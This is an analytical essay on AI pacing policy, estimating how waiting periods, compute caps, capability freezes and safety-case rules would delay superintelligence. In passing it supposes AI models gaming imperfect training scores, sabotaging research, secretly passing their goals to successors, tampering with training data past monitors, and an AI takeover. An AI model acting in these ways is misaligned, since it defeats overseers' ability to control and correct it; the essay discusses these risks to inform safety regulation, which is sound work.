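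But repetition doesn't explain everything. If the postponed model had doubled the speed of research as soon as it was ready, postponing it for six weeks would have set research back three weeks. A setback of 2 to 3 days is only 5% to 7% of the six weeks, as if the company's research had run about 6% slower during that time and then returned to normal.

The loss is so small because research continues while pretraining is postponed. Six more weeks of experiments can go into the model's design, so a model that starts training in January should be better than the one that would have started in November. The company can also keep improving its existing models with further training, and it may be able to use the idle chips for experiments. Under a waiting period, by contrast, a finished model sits unused for capabilities research while people work with a weaker one. Even doubling Lifland's figure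 would give a loss of less than a week.

A postponement would matter more if the company also stopped the research that contributes to the next model. Calling both policies, with and without the research stop, a six-week pause would hide most of the difference between them.

### Counting model generations

Häggström got 84 days by multiplying six model generations by a 14-day wait. This is correct if the rule stops research and no overhang of unused improvements builds up during the waits. Under the rule that Amodei proposes, research continues with the old model, so each wait loses only the extra progress the new model would have added. If each of the six generations made research 1.5 times as fast as the last, six 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 28 days. If each made it twice as fast, the delay would be 42 days. Gould and Bostock's 37 days falls between the two, so their result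 is compatible with six generations if research continues during the waits. To get 84 days from the logarithmic rule, the speed-up would have to grow about 400-fold.

A deeper problem with counting generations is that their number depends partly on naming. A company that now releases one large upgrade could release the same improvement in four smaller steps. Multiplying the wait by the number of generations would then quadruple the estimated delay, although the final model would be the same. The table gives the total delay as a multiple of one wait, assuming that the speed-up rises eightfold altogether and that each wait is short compared with the time between models.

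| How the speed-up rises eightfold | Delay if research continues | Delay if research stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 models, each twice as fast as the last | 1.5 waits | 3 waits |
| 6 models, each 41% faster | 1.8 waits | 6 waits |
| 12 models, each 19% faster | 1.9 waits | 12 waits |

If research continues, dividing the improvement into smaller steps raises the delay towards a limit of 2.08 waits, the value from the logarithmic rule. Smaller steps mean more waits, but researchers lose less during each one. If research stops, the delay keeps growing with the number of models.

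Häggström already thought 84 days was far too little. Replacing his count with a takeoff model cuts that figure by more than half, so the 14-day commitment looks even weaker than he thought.

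## Testing which assumptions move the result

Gould and Bostock's 126-day estimate depends on assumptions about chips, research taste, training time and the size of each improvement. Changing one can move the baseline date, the delay or both. A change that moves the baseline by years may move the delay by only a few days.

### Why a later date need not mean a longer delay

Under the logarithmic rule, the delay depends on how much AI's speed-up grows during the takeoff, not on how long the growth takes. The table uses the more exact calculation for a 60-day wait, with a speed-up that rises from 2 to 16.

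| Time for the speed-up to double | Time to go from 2 to 16 without a wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 90 days | 100 days |
| 180 days | About 1.5 years | 115 days |
| 4.5 years | 13.5 years | 123 days |

The slowest takeoff lasts about 55 times as long as the fastest, but its delay is only 23% longer.

Many public arguments about timelines therefore have little bearing on the delay. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. They were asked about an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. If they agreed on how much AI will eventually speed up research, they should estimate similar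 delays for the same waiting period. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the dates dramatically, but this warning applies much more to the baseline date than to the delay.

Some people expect superintelligence late, or never, because they think AI will not speed up research very much. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, distinguishes a slow takeoff, in which AI still transforms the world within years of automating science, from no takeoff at all. She suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks expect no takeoff. They think automation might speed up research modestly, or might only keep it from slowing down. If the speed-up rises only from 2 to 3, a 60-day wait causes a delay of about 24 days, whether the rise takes one year or twenty. Estimating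 the delay for someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 therefore requires knowing whether they expect a slow takeoff or none.

The baseline date affects the delay if the law comes late. Each time the speed-up doubles before the law takes effect, the delay caused by a 60-day wait shrinks by about 40 days.

### How much the supply of chips limits research

Suppose AI makes a company's researchers four times as fast but the company has no more chips for experiments than before. Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli also used, gives the result:

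software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

With computing unchanged, software progress runs 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better software and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 ≈ 1.76 times as fast.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour and notes that the choice makes a big difference. Estimates of how much faster researchers would have to become to double overall progress reflect the same disagreement. Greenblatt estimates about 5.3 times and understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos Preview that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40 if it meant the fourfold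 figure from its staff survey. Greenblatt is very sceptical of that number. In the formula, speedups of 5.3, 8 and 40 correspond to labour exponents of 0.55, 0.44 and 0.25.

The next table shows the resulting delays from a 60-day wait over the period when the speed-up in labour rises from 4 to 30. It stops at 30 because Greenblatt trusts the formula only up to about that value, so the delays cover only part of the progress towards superintelligence.

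| Exponent on labour | Overall speed-up when labour is 4 times as fast | Overall speed-up when labour is 30 times as fast | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 24 days |
| 0.30 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 29 days |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 45 days |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 58 days |
| 0.70 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 77 days |
| 1.00 (chips for experiments don't matter) | 3.0 | 20.3 | 115 days |

Dropping the assumption of a computing bottleneck would roughly double the estimated delay, and assuming a tighter bottleneck would shorten it. The company keeps its chips during the wait, so the more chips limit research, the less it loses by using an older model. A tighter bottleneck also makes superintelligence arrive later in the baseline. People who expect the most explosive takeoff should therefore expect each day of waiting to cause more delay, at least while the wait is short compared with the time the speed-up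 takes to double.

Companies report big gains in labour but modest gains in results, which is some evidence for a tight bottleneck. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted the fourfold figure in Anthropic's survey, partly because an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He thought a labour speed-up of about 1.6 times was more realistic, and expected a smaller effect on overall progress because research also needs chips.

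Greenblatt, however, thinks research behaves more like this formula than like the takeoff model's equation, which caps what extra labour can achieve. The acceleration at Anthropic this year is some evidence for his view, though Tadepalli would attribute a good part of it to added chips.

The two views diverge most above a thirtyfold speed-up in labour, where nobody has data. If there is a hard limit, the speed-up levels off as research approaches it, and further waits cause almost no delay. The AI Futures Project's interval for the ceiling is 2 to 201 times the present pace. With a ceiling at the low end, better coding could account for at most 42 days of delay from a 60-day wait, and with one at the high end, at most about 320 days. Any further delay would have to come from AI's growing research taste.

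### Whether research taste improves as fast as coding

In the takeoff model, one number represents the quality of all researchers' judgements. ronbodkin's November model splits that number in two but otherwise closely follows the AI Futures Project's model.

The first part, which he calls transfer, is the share of a gain in a small experiment that survives when the company tries the same idea at full scale. The second, validity, is how well the company's measurements track what it wants, such as a better or more original model. Suppose a new training method raises a small model's score on a coding test. If the gain disappears in a large model, the method failed on transfer. If the large model also scores higher but doesn't write better software, the method failed on validity.

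AI should learn to judge transfer fairly quickly, because every large training run returns a score to learn from. Training AI to judge validity is much harder, because a model's true value may become clear only after months of real-world use, and an AI that learns from an imperfect score may learn to game it. ronbodkin therefore assumes that for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI's judgement improves by 3 standard deviations on transfer, as in the original model, but by only 0.5 on validity. If a standard deviation is worth as much as in the original model, the first rate multiplies the value of a researcher's judgement by about 3.5 and the second by about 1.24.

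In his model, this change moves Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) from June 2027 to February 2029.

METR's tests support the distinction but don't measure the rate. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

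The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects a human bottleneck to last even after AI can do every task that people can specify, because the work between those tasks is essential but hard to formalise. He cites software engineering, in which many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster. His own group also found weaknesses in creativity and judgement when it tested AI agents on open-ended research, though he gives these little weight because AI may soon overcome them. His caution is reasonable, since a weakness in June 2026 is poor evidence about AI in 2028. ronbodkin's date depends on his 0.5 holding through years of progress.

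Moving the baseline date for TED-AI back 20 months, from mid-2027 to February 2029, increases the delay from a 60-day wait only from about 108 days to about 120. Both estimates assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and that the speed-up grows 8.4-fold before TED-AI, the factor that reproduced Lifland's delays in the previous section.

But the speed-up may not grow as much in the slower case, because AI with worse judgement helps less at any given level of coding skill, and new chips have more time to arrive. At the 180% annual growth in ronbodkin's model, computing power increases about 1.7-fold between January and July 2027, but about 8.5-fold by February 2029. More of the progress towards TED-AI would then come from chips, which the rule doesn't slow. If the speed-up grew only fourfold, the delay would fall to about 80 days. Slower improvement in taste therefore probably shortens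 the delay by weeks, while postponing the baseline by more than a year and a half.

ronbodkin also models how researchers divide their time between implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing AI agents. His pacing scenario gives them extra work, on the assumption that humans must understand the research and answer for it. A waiting period would add less delay on top of such a requirement than it would alone. If research is already waiting for people to understand the last result, giving them a slightly older AI costs little.

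### Training time between models

Since August, the takeoff model has included the time a company needs to train an AI, so Gould and Bostock's result should already account for it. A forecaster who builds a simpler model without training time will get a longer delay.

Imagine two forecasters who agree on the baseline, with a speed-up that goes from 2 to 16. One assumes that improvements reach researchers at once. The other assumes that training takes 90 days, and therefore needs a stronger feedback loop to explain the same growth. They would calculate these delays for a 60-day wait:

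| Time for the speed-up to double | No training time | 90 days of training |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 115 days | 92 days |
| 30 days | 100 days | 56 days |

The delay is shorter in the right-hand column because the slowdown caused by the wait partly offsets the wait's effect. With 90 days of training, the researchers' tools are already well behind the company's newest methods before any wait begins. When the wait slows progress, the methods advance less during those 90 days, so training leaves the tools less far behind. This offset is absent when training takes no time, because training then creates no gap.

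The bottom right figure is probably too low, because a company whose research was accelerating that fast would not keep spending three months on each training run. In a 2025 analysis, Tom Davidson concluded that the need to retrain models from scratch would slow an intelligence explosion somewhat without preventing it, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. If runs in the fast case took only 10 days, the delay would be about 91 days, close to the figure with no training time.

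A company can also improve an existing model within days or weeks, without new pretraining, by training it further or giving it better software tools. An estimate should therefore use the average training time across big and small improvements, which could fall considerably during the takeoff. Longer training moves the baseline later if the strength of the feedback loop stays the same. This effect is smaller in models fitted to the observed pace of progress, because that pace already reflects any training lag.

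### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

The takeoff model describes progress as a smooth curve, but some new models are much better than the ones before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyzes one such case, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It quotes Anthropic's explanation that people made the main advances without significant help from the AI models then available. The company had given outside reviewers further details but couldn't publish them. Another likely cause of the jump was more training compute.

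The delay is shorter if the speed-up rises in jumps than if it rises smoothly by the same total amount. If one new model raised the speed-up eightfold, a 60-day wait would delay later progress by about 53 days, compared with about 125 days if the same rise came in many tiny steps. In an extreme case, a company might train a superintelligence directly from a model that was only modestly useful for research. The waiting period would then start after superintelligence existed, so it would not delay its arrival.

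Real jumps have been much smaller than eightfold, at least in their effect on research. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate in February that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos Preview, their average estimate was four times. Todd doesn't take either survey at face value, but if both are right, Greenblatt's formula gives overall speed-ups of about 1.31 and 1.76. A 60-day wait for the jump from 1.31 to 1.76 would set research back by 15 days. Dividing the same improvement into many small steps, each with its own wait, would increase the delay only to 18 days.

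The smooth curve is therefore a fairly safe assumption as long as jumps stay around that size. Jumps matter more to the baseline, because a single unexpected one could bring superintelligence forward by months. They also make a law's effect less predictable, because a model that arrived just before the law came into force might avoid the wait, while one that arrived a week later would have to complete it.

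### The speed-up at the start

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a central value of 1.7 for the present speed-up from AI, with a range of about 1.2 to 2.4. If the final speed-up stays the same, starting from 1.2 instead of 1.7 adds 21 days to the delay from a 60-day wait, and starting from 2.4 subtracts 21 days. Tadepalli's reading implies a present speed-up of about 1.36, which makes the delay 13 days longer than starting from 1.7.

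Weaker AI today makes the wait more effective because more of the acceleration is still to come, so the rule can slow more of it. This effect disappears if AI's help is weaker at every stage, including the last. If both the initial and the final speed-up are 20% lower, their ratio doesn't change, and neither does the delay.

Greenblatt draws nearly the same distinction when explaining why learning that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive would have halved the estimated time to human-level AI research. Almost all of that change would have come from thinking that AI was already further along, rather than from expecting faster progress from the same point. If AI is further along, the rule also causes less delay, because less acceleration remains for it to slow.

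The choice of measurement can distort the estimate more than moving across METR's whole range. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A forecaster who used 8 as the initial speed-up, without changing the final one, would wrongly remove 93 days from the delay and conclude that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about a month.

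### What a median leaves out

Lifland's delays are medians over many runs of the takeoff model. Each run uses different values for the uncertain inputs, such as the exponents and the growth in taste.

A median doesn't show how far apart the runs are. Five runs with delays of 10, 60, 126, 200 and 500 days have a median of 126, and so do five runs with delays of 120, 123, 126, 130 and 135. A government deciding whether to rely on the rule might care more about the 10-day run in the first set, which has almost no delay, than about the median.

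The runs also share every assumption the modellers chose not to vary. All of Lifland's runs use his generous assumptions about the law's starting date and coverage. If either is wrong, all the estimated delays are too long, and readers can't tell this from the spread of results. The spread also doesn't reflect errors in the equations. If validity should have its own equation, as ronbodkin thinks, then varying the speed of a single kind of taste doesn't fully cover the uncertainty.

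The figure of 126 days is the exact result of one takeoff model with one set of inputs, but as a forecast it is too precise by at least one digit. Under the logarithmic rule, getting the delay from a 60-day wait right to the nearest day would require knowing the growth in the speed-up to within about 1%. METR could not settle even whether progress at Anthropic today is 1.3 or 3 times its old pace. Gould and Bostock also describe the result as about four months, which is better, though it still suggests more agreement about the inputs than there is.

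Greenblatt's range for the labour exponent would by itself change the 126-day estimate to anything from about 60 to about 170 days, if the delay all the way to superintelligence varied in the same proportion as in the earlier table. Allowing also for differences in the starting speed-up, training time and jumps, a reasonable estimate for a 60-day wait that covers every improvement is two to six months. The delay could also be well below two months, mainly if chips or human judgement limit research more than these models assume. It is hard to find plausible inputs that turn 60 days into the full year Amodei hoped for, because by the logarithmic rule the speed-up would have to grow more than 400-fold after the wait began.

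Forecasters could narrow the range most by measuring how much worse research goes with a model that is two months old. In METR's pilot experiment, people with Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. Under Greenblatt's formula, going back to the older model would slow software progress by about 28%. Repeating the experiment every few months, with models 60 days apart and tasks that depend on judgement, would replace several guesses in the takeoff model with a measurement.

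## Comparing the wait with other limits on AI research

A government would need a wait much longer than 60 days, or a different kind of rule, to delay superintelligence by a year. The alternatives also differ in when they slow research, how easily an auditor can check them and what they cost.

### The 15% compute cap

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to improving capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's version, companies move most of their research computing to other work and regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an outside auditor checks the disclosures. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, though they say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

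Their example of a disclosure, with a slightly looser cap of 20%, shows how much a company would have to change.

| Use of computing power | No cap | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 66% includes 2% that the company spends on customer answers it later trains on. If these answers weren't counted, a company could produce training data and call it customer service.

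A rough calculation shows where a delay of about a year could come from:

1. Going from 66% to 15% leaves the company with 4.4 times less computing power for capabilities.
2. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On the same curve, 4.4 times less makes it about 2.8 times slower. The slowdown is smaller than the cut because researchers can drop their least promising experiments first, and because a company that has made fewer discoveries has easier ones left.
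3. If superintelligence were a year away without the cap, it would now be 2.8 years away, a delay of 22 months. But the company keeps buying chips. If its total computing power grows by 180% a year, as in ronbodkin's model, the 15% share grows too, and the delay falls to about 11 months.

The growth in chips also limits the delay. After about 17 months, 15% of the company's computing power equals 66% of what it had at the start, so on these assumptions the cap can never cause a delay of more than 17 months. To keep research computing constant, the regulator would have to lower the cap to about 5% after one year.

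Unlike the delay from a short wait, the delay from a cap depends heavily on how long the takeoff would otherwise have lasted.

| Time to superintelligence without a rule | Delay from a 15% cap |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months |
| 1 year | 11 months |
| 3 years | 16 months |

If superintelligence is a year away, a 20% cap would delay it by about 8 months and a 10% cap by about 15 months. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested something close to a 10% cap. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on published safety research. That would leave 5% for capabilities, plus another 5% that is assumed to leak from the safety research.

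Tadepalli argues that growth in research computing explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, and concludes that anyone who thinks chips drive most AI progress should prefer a cap to a wait. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models an even stronger link between computing power and progress. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete, so a company takes twice as long to reach any given length. A government could try to exploit this link by limiting how many chips companies get in the first place. However, the model assumes that software alone cannot drive a takeoff, so it probably overestimates what a limit on chips would achieve if AI can greatly improve its own software.

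### Waiting six months or more

Lengthening the wait is the simplest change to Amodei's proposal. Under the logarithmic rule, the delay grows in proportion to the wait. Gould and Bostock's results give 2.64 or 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, so a one-year delay would require a wait of 138 or 174 days, or roughly four and a half to six months.

This is a rough extrapolation from two results, and the true figure is higher because the rule overstates the effect of long waits. If each day of waiting after the sixtieth added 1.9 days of delay, the average for waits between 14 and 60 days, a one-year delay would require a wait of 184 days. If each added only one day, as in the long waits of the four-stage example, it would require 299 days. A one-year delay therefore seems to require a wait of six to ten months.

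The AI Futures Project's nine-month wait falls within this range. Under the same two assumptions, it would delay superintelligence by about 11 to 18 months, which is similar to the delay from the 15% cap or somewhat longer. But it would be a drastic rule, because if it took effect on 1 January 2027, researchers would immediately have to go back to models trained before April 2026.

The group sees several advantages in such a long wait. It would delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or secretly align the next model to itself. The public would probably get each new model before the company's own researchers did, which reverses the usual order and gives society more time to respond. People who doubt that AI will speed up research very much might also accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect.

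### Freezing the level of AI used for research

Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, also discuss a freeze, which bans companies from doing AI research with any model above a fixed capability level. A nine-month wait delays improvements to the researchers' tools, while a freeze prevents those improvements entirely.

The delay depends almost entirely on the capability level at which a law freezes AI. Suppose AI's speed-up of research would otherwise grow exponentially from 1.7 to 27 over a year, which is roughly what Gould and Bostock's 14-day result implies. If a law froze the speed-up at 10, research would reach the point it would otherwise have reached by the end of that year about 3 months late. Freezing it at 4 would cause a delay of about 17 months, and freezing it at today's 1.7 would cause a delay of more than four years. New chips would shorten all of these delays, especially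 the longest. Lawmakers setting the level would therefore need to know how much a given capability speeds up research. METR's wide range for Anthropic shows that this is hard to measure even for existing models.

A freeze at a low level would also let foreign competitors overtake the companies it covers. The AI Futures Project thinks a constant level would be feasible within one country only if it were fairly high.

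Forethought is worried about what happens when a rule of this kind ends. It examines the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China halt software progress from about 2030 while the supply of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033. If the agreement then collapsed, the intelligence explosion would happen 25 times faster than it would have in 2030, so what would have taken a year would take about two weeks.

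A domestic cap creates a smaller version of the same danger, because the chips it moves to customers stay in the company's data centres. A company that went back from 15% to 66% could immediately do research about 2.8 times as fast. The AI Futures Project thinks the problem is less serious for domestic rules because it expects them to last for a shorter time.

### Slowing research now or later

elifland and romeo prefer the cap for its immediate slowdown and the wait or freeze for its long-term benefits. They rate caps as about equally good or slightly better, but say that they may well change their minds. If politics were no obstacle, they would combine the two. Since they think the choice is close, they would support whichever is much more feasible.

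The wait would take much longer than a 15% cap to have a large effect. AI now makes AI research go about 1.7 times as fast, so even a complete ban on using AI for research would slow progress by only 41%. In the rough calculation above, the cap would slow it by 64% from the first day. Much later, the newest model might speed up research by a factor of 20, while a long wait restricts researchers to a model that speeds it up by a factor of 4. The wait would then slow research by 80%, and the cap would still slow it by about 64% compared with an uncapped company that has the same chips.

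Time gained late in the takeoff is probably more valuable, because the models are then more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. A constant cap gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, which the AI Futures Project considers a drawback. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* criticizes pauses for a similar reason and recommends limits on research computing that change with circumstances, plus a tax on deployment above a certain capability. A regulator could start with a loose cap and tighten it as models improve, but it would need to measure their capabilities reliably and act quickly when they jumped.

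Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather block the internal use of new models than move computing power. elifland and romeo published their comparison early because of his proposal. Hubinger discusses blocking mainly as part of a system based on risk assessments. It fits well there because if an assessor finds one model dangerous, the company can keep that model out of its research without cutting the computing power for everything else.

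The AI Futures Project's point about sabotage also supports Hubinger. Under a 15% cap, the newest model could still design its successor with fewer chips. If that model were secretly trying to pass on its own goals, having fewer chips might not stop it, but a ban on using it for research would at least postpone the attempt. The best counterargument is that a wait does little to slow the industry today, when weaker AI still does much of the work under human direction.

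### Checking the rules and paying for them

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that checking either a wait or a cap requires verified accounts of nearly all the company's computing power. A wait looks easier to check than a cap because the auditor only has to find out which model the researchers used, but without those accounts a company could run the forbidden model on chips that the auditor doesn't know about.

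Lifland applies the same argument to a rule requiring approval for large training runs, since a company could train on undeclared chips. He also thinks delaying training without slowing software research is a poor way to gain time, partly because China might steal the unused software improvements before the government approved the next run.

Cheating has a more predictable effect under a cap than under a wait. If a company used 21% of its computing power for capabilities instead of 15%, the 11-month delay in the rough calculation would shrink to about 8 months. Under a wait, even a few conversations with the newest model could help a lot.

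The two rules affect a company's business differently. A wait lets the company keep all its research chips, and under Amodei's version it can sell the new model from the first day. elifland and romeo also consider a "uniform" wait that covers outside customers, which would cost the company much more revenue. Under a cap, the company can sell far more access to its existing models. In Dean and Larsen's example, the customers' share of computing power rises from 19% to 51%. The extra sales could raise profits for a while if demand is strong enough, but investors who are paying for future models would have to wait longer for them.

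*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take extra computing power for safety research from either its customers or its capabilities research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't change when better models arrive. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability, but customers get better models later. If finishing the takeoff would improve customer services by more than a certain threshold, it is better to take the computing power from customers. Below that threshold, cutting capabilities research is worthwhile as well.

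Gan's results challenge the view that a cap is valuable mainly for the delay it causes. In a case where full-speed AI development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These figures rely on assumptions about how effectively safety research uses chips to make AI safer, and there is little evidence for those assumptions. But the figures suggest that a cap should specify where the freed computing power goes. In Dean and Larsen's example, most of it goes to customers.

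### Requiring evidence of safety

Amodei's outline would also give the government power to block dangerous models. Lifland quotes him as favouring blocks on models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A safety case is a company's argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found it unconvincing, the company would have to stop until it had dealt with their objections.

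In August, the AI Futures Project said its best guess at the ideal system was a limit on risk. Several independent groups would estimate the danger from each company's work over a coming period, and the government might require the average estimate to stay below, for instance, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. In the project's example, if development runs at full speed, AI goes from automating all coding to outperforming top experts in 1.5 years, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The limit might reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project admitted that 1% a month is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

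Such a system is attractive because it slows companies only when slowing them reduces risk. A company could also earn permission to continue by fixing the problem. For example, if its model had tried to sabotage research, the company could withdraw the model or switch to a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. A cap or a fixed wait doesn't directly reward either step.

By the end of November, the group was arguing against relying on this approach now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares doing so to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Blocking dangerous models also does not address other dangers, such as the theft of research methods that a company has discovered but not yet used.

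Westover's other main objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable of doing serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and might officially approve dangerous models. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because he trusts the companies' own judgement even less. His disagreement with Amodei is about whether to rely on that power or on a compute cap to slow progress.

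The wording of a safety-evidence rule doesn't determine how long a delay it would cause. The delay could be zero if every model passed, or very long if no company could make an acceptable safety case. If one new model in four failed and each failure took four months to fix, the average wait would be 30 days. The actual delay would depend on whether the failures came at large improvements or small ones, and on whether the auditors resisted pressure to approve models.

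The table compares the rules. The delays are to superintelligence, except for Dean and Larsen's, which they give for the intelligence explosion.

| Rule | Estimated delay | When it slows research most | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Late in the takeoff | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Late in the takeoff | Gould and Bostock |
| Nine-month wait | 11 to 18 months | Late in the takeoff | Rough extrapolation |
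| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | About a year | From the start | Dean and Larsen |
| Freeze at a speed-up of 10 | Up to 3 months | After models pass that level | Illustrative calculation |
| Freeze at a speed-up of 4 | Up to 17 months | After models pass that level | Illustrative calculation |
| Safety evidence required | From none to indefinite | When a model fails | Depends on the auditors |

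## Judging what a few months of delay are worth

Many readers will conclude from the 126-day estimate that a 60-day wait does little. Gould and Bostock claim only that it falls short of Amodei's year or two, and they leave open whether even that would be enough. Getting from 126 days to "the rule does little" takes an argument along these lines:

1. The purpose of the rule is to gain calendar time before superintelligence.
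2. Making superintelligence safe requires at least an extra year or two.
3. A 60-day wait gains about four months.
4. Four months is far less than a year, so the rule does little.

The four-month estimate is uncertain, but it is the best-supported part of this argument. The rule could have effects besides gaining time, and nobody knows how much time safety requires. The conclusion also assumes that extra time is nearly worthless unless it is enough to finish the safety work. But a company that needs another year to make its models safe could still do the most urgent third of the work in four months.

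### Other reasons to make companies wait

In September, Amodei described pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. On that description, the safety work and outside evaluation each model gets before a company builds on it matter more than when superintelligence arrives.

annawang designed a waiting period with this in mind, as a minimum time for safety testing. Suppose a full set of tests takes six weeks and a company finishes a better model every two weeks. Without a wait, a model may have helped to build three successors by the time its test results arrive, and all three may have inherited its flaws. Under a 60-day wait, the results arrive 18 days before researchers can use the model to improve later ones. The 126-day figure doesn't include this benefit.

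However, a waiting period alone doesn't require anyone to act on the test results. A company could discover a serious flaw on day 42 and still start using the model on day 61. Amodei's outline would separately let the government block internal use of a dangerous model. The testing is worth much more if the law contains both provisions.

A wait also limits how often one AI can help build a better one. If each model helps build the next and every new model has to wait 60 days, there can be at most about six generations a year, however fast research becomes. A 14-day wait allows 26. With no rule, a generation might take a week late in the takeoff. A regulator could probably follow six generations a year, although each might be a much bigger improvement than the last.

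Finally, companies and auditors could learn from a short wait how to operate a longer one. Lifland gives this as a reason to welcome Anthropic's 14 days. Companies and auditors would find out, for example, which projects are hard to classify as safety or capabilities research. If an agency later needed a six-month wait, it could extend a rule that people already knew how to check. Leicht expects policymakers to try to pace AI in the near future whether or not anyone has prepared for it, and warns that they will adopt a flawed policy if nobody has worked out a better one.

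### Releasing the model during the wait

Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, likes the waiting period but wants companies to release the model to the public during that period. Under his amendment, no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time before the release to make the model honest and add safeguards against uses such as designing bioweapons. The public version might also refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to speed up their own. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, was already available to the public.

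Patel thinks this would help developers improve alignment through experience and would show the public and governments what AI can do. It would also make it harder for the leading company to concentrate power and reduce the pressure on companies to race.

Without such a rule, he expects companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer and longer. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance AI research, such as building user interfaces, agreeing terms with cloud providers and teaching the model to make slides. New releases may also become unpopular once they start to replace white-collar workers. A company that thinks it is close to superintelligence also has less reason to care about revenue from its current products. Even if the delay before release stayed at two months, faster progress would put the secret models further ahead of the public ones.

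Patel argues that a company which can't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build the next one. He is replying to people who say the best internal models are already too dangerous to release. He compares using such a model internally to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it is too dangerous to take to the park. The comparison works well for monitoring, since a company whose monitors can't catch a model helping a customer make a weapon probably can't catch a group of agents tampering with training data either. It is weaker for jailbreaks, the tricks by which determined users get a model to ignore its safeguards. A company's own researchers have little reason to try them, so a vulnerability that makes a model unsafe to release could matter much less inside the company.

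If the public version refuses to do AI research, three months of public use will reveal little about how the model behaves when it does AI research, which is the behaviour the rule is about. Testers inside the company would still have to study that.

The amendment should lengthen the delay. If preparing a release takes a month, the real wait is 120 days, so Lifland's estimate of about 5 months' delay to TED-AI from a 90-day wait would be too low. A company could never use a model in its AI research without releasing it, so a company that considered its new models too dangerous for the public would have to wait indefinitely to use them.

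### How much time safety needs

Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The group doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the safety research. The ten-year delay in its scenario *AI 2040* gives an idea of how many years it means. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down until the world is ready, but doesn't think they can prevent it altogether.

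Part of this disagreement is about the goal. An extra year that cut the chance of disaster from 40% to 10% would greatly reduce the risk, but the remaining risk would not be very small. But Amodei also wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland takes him to mean that slowing down within the United States would probably be enough, but Lifland thinks it would not.

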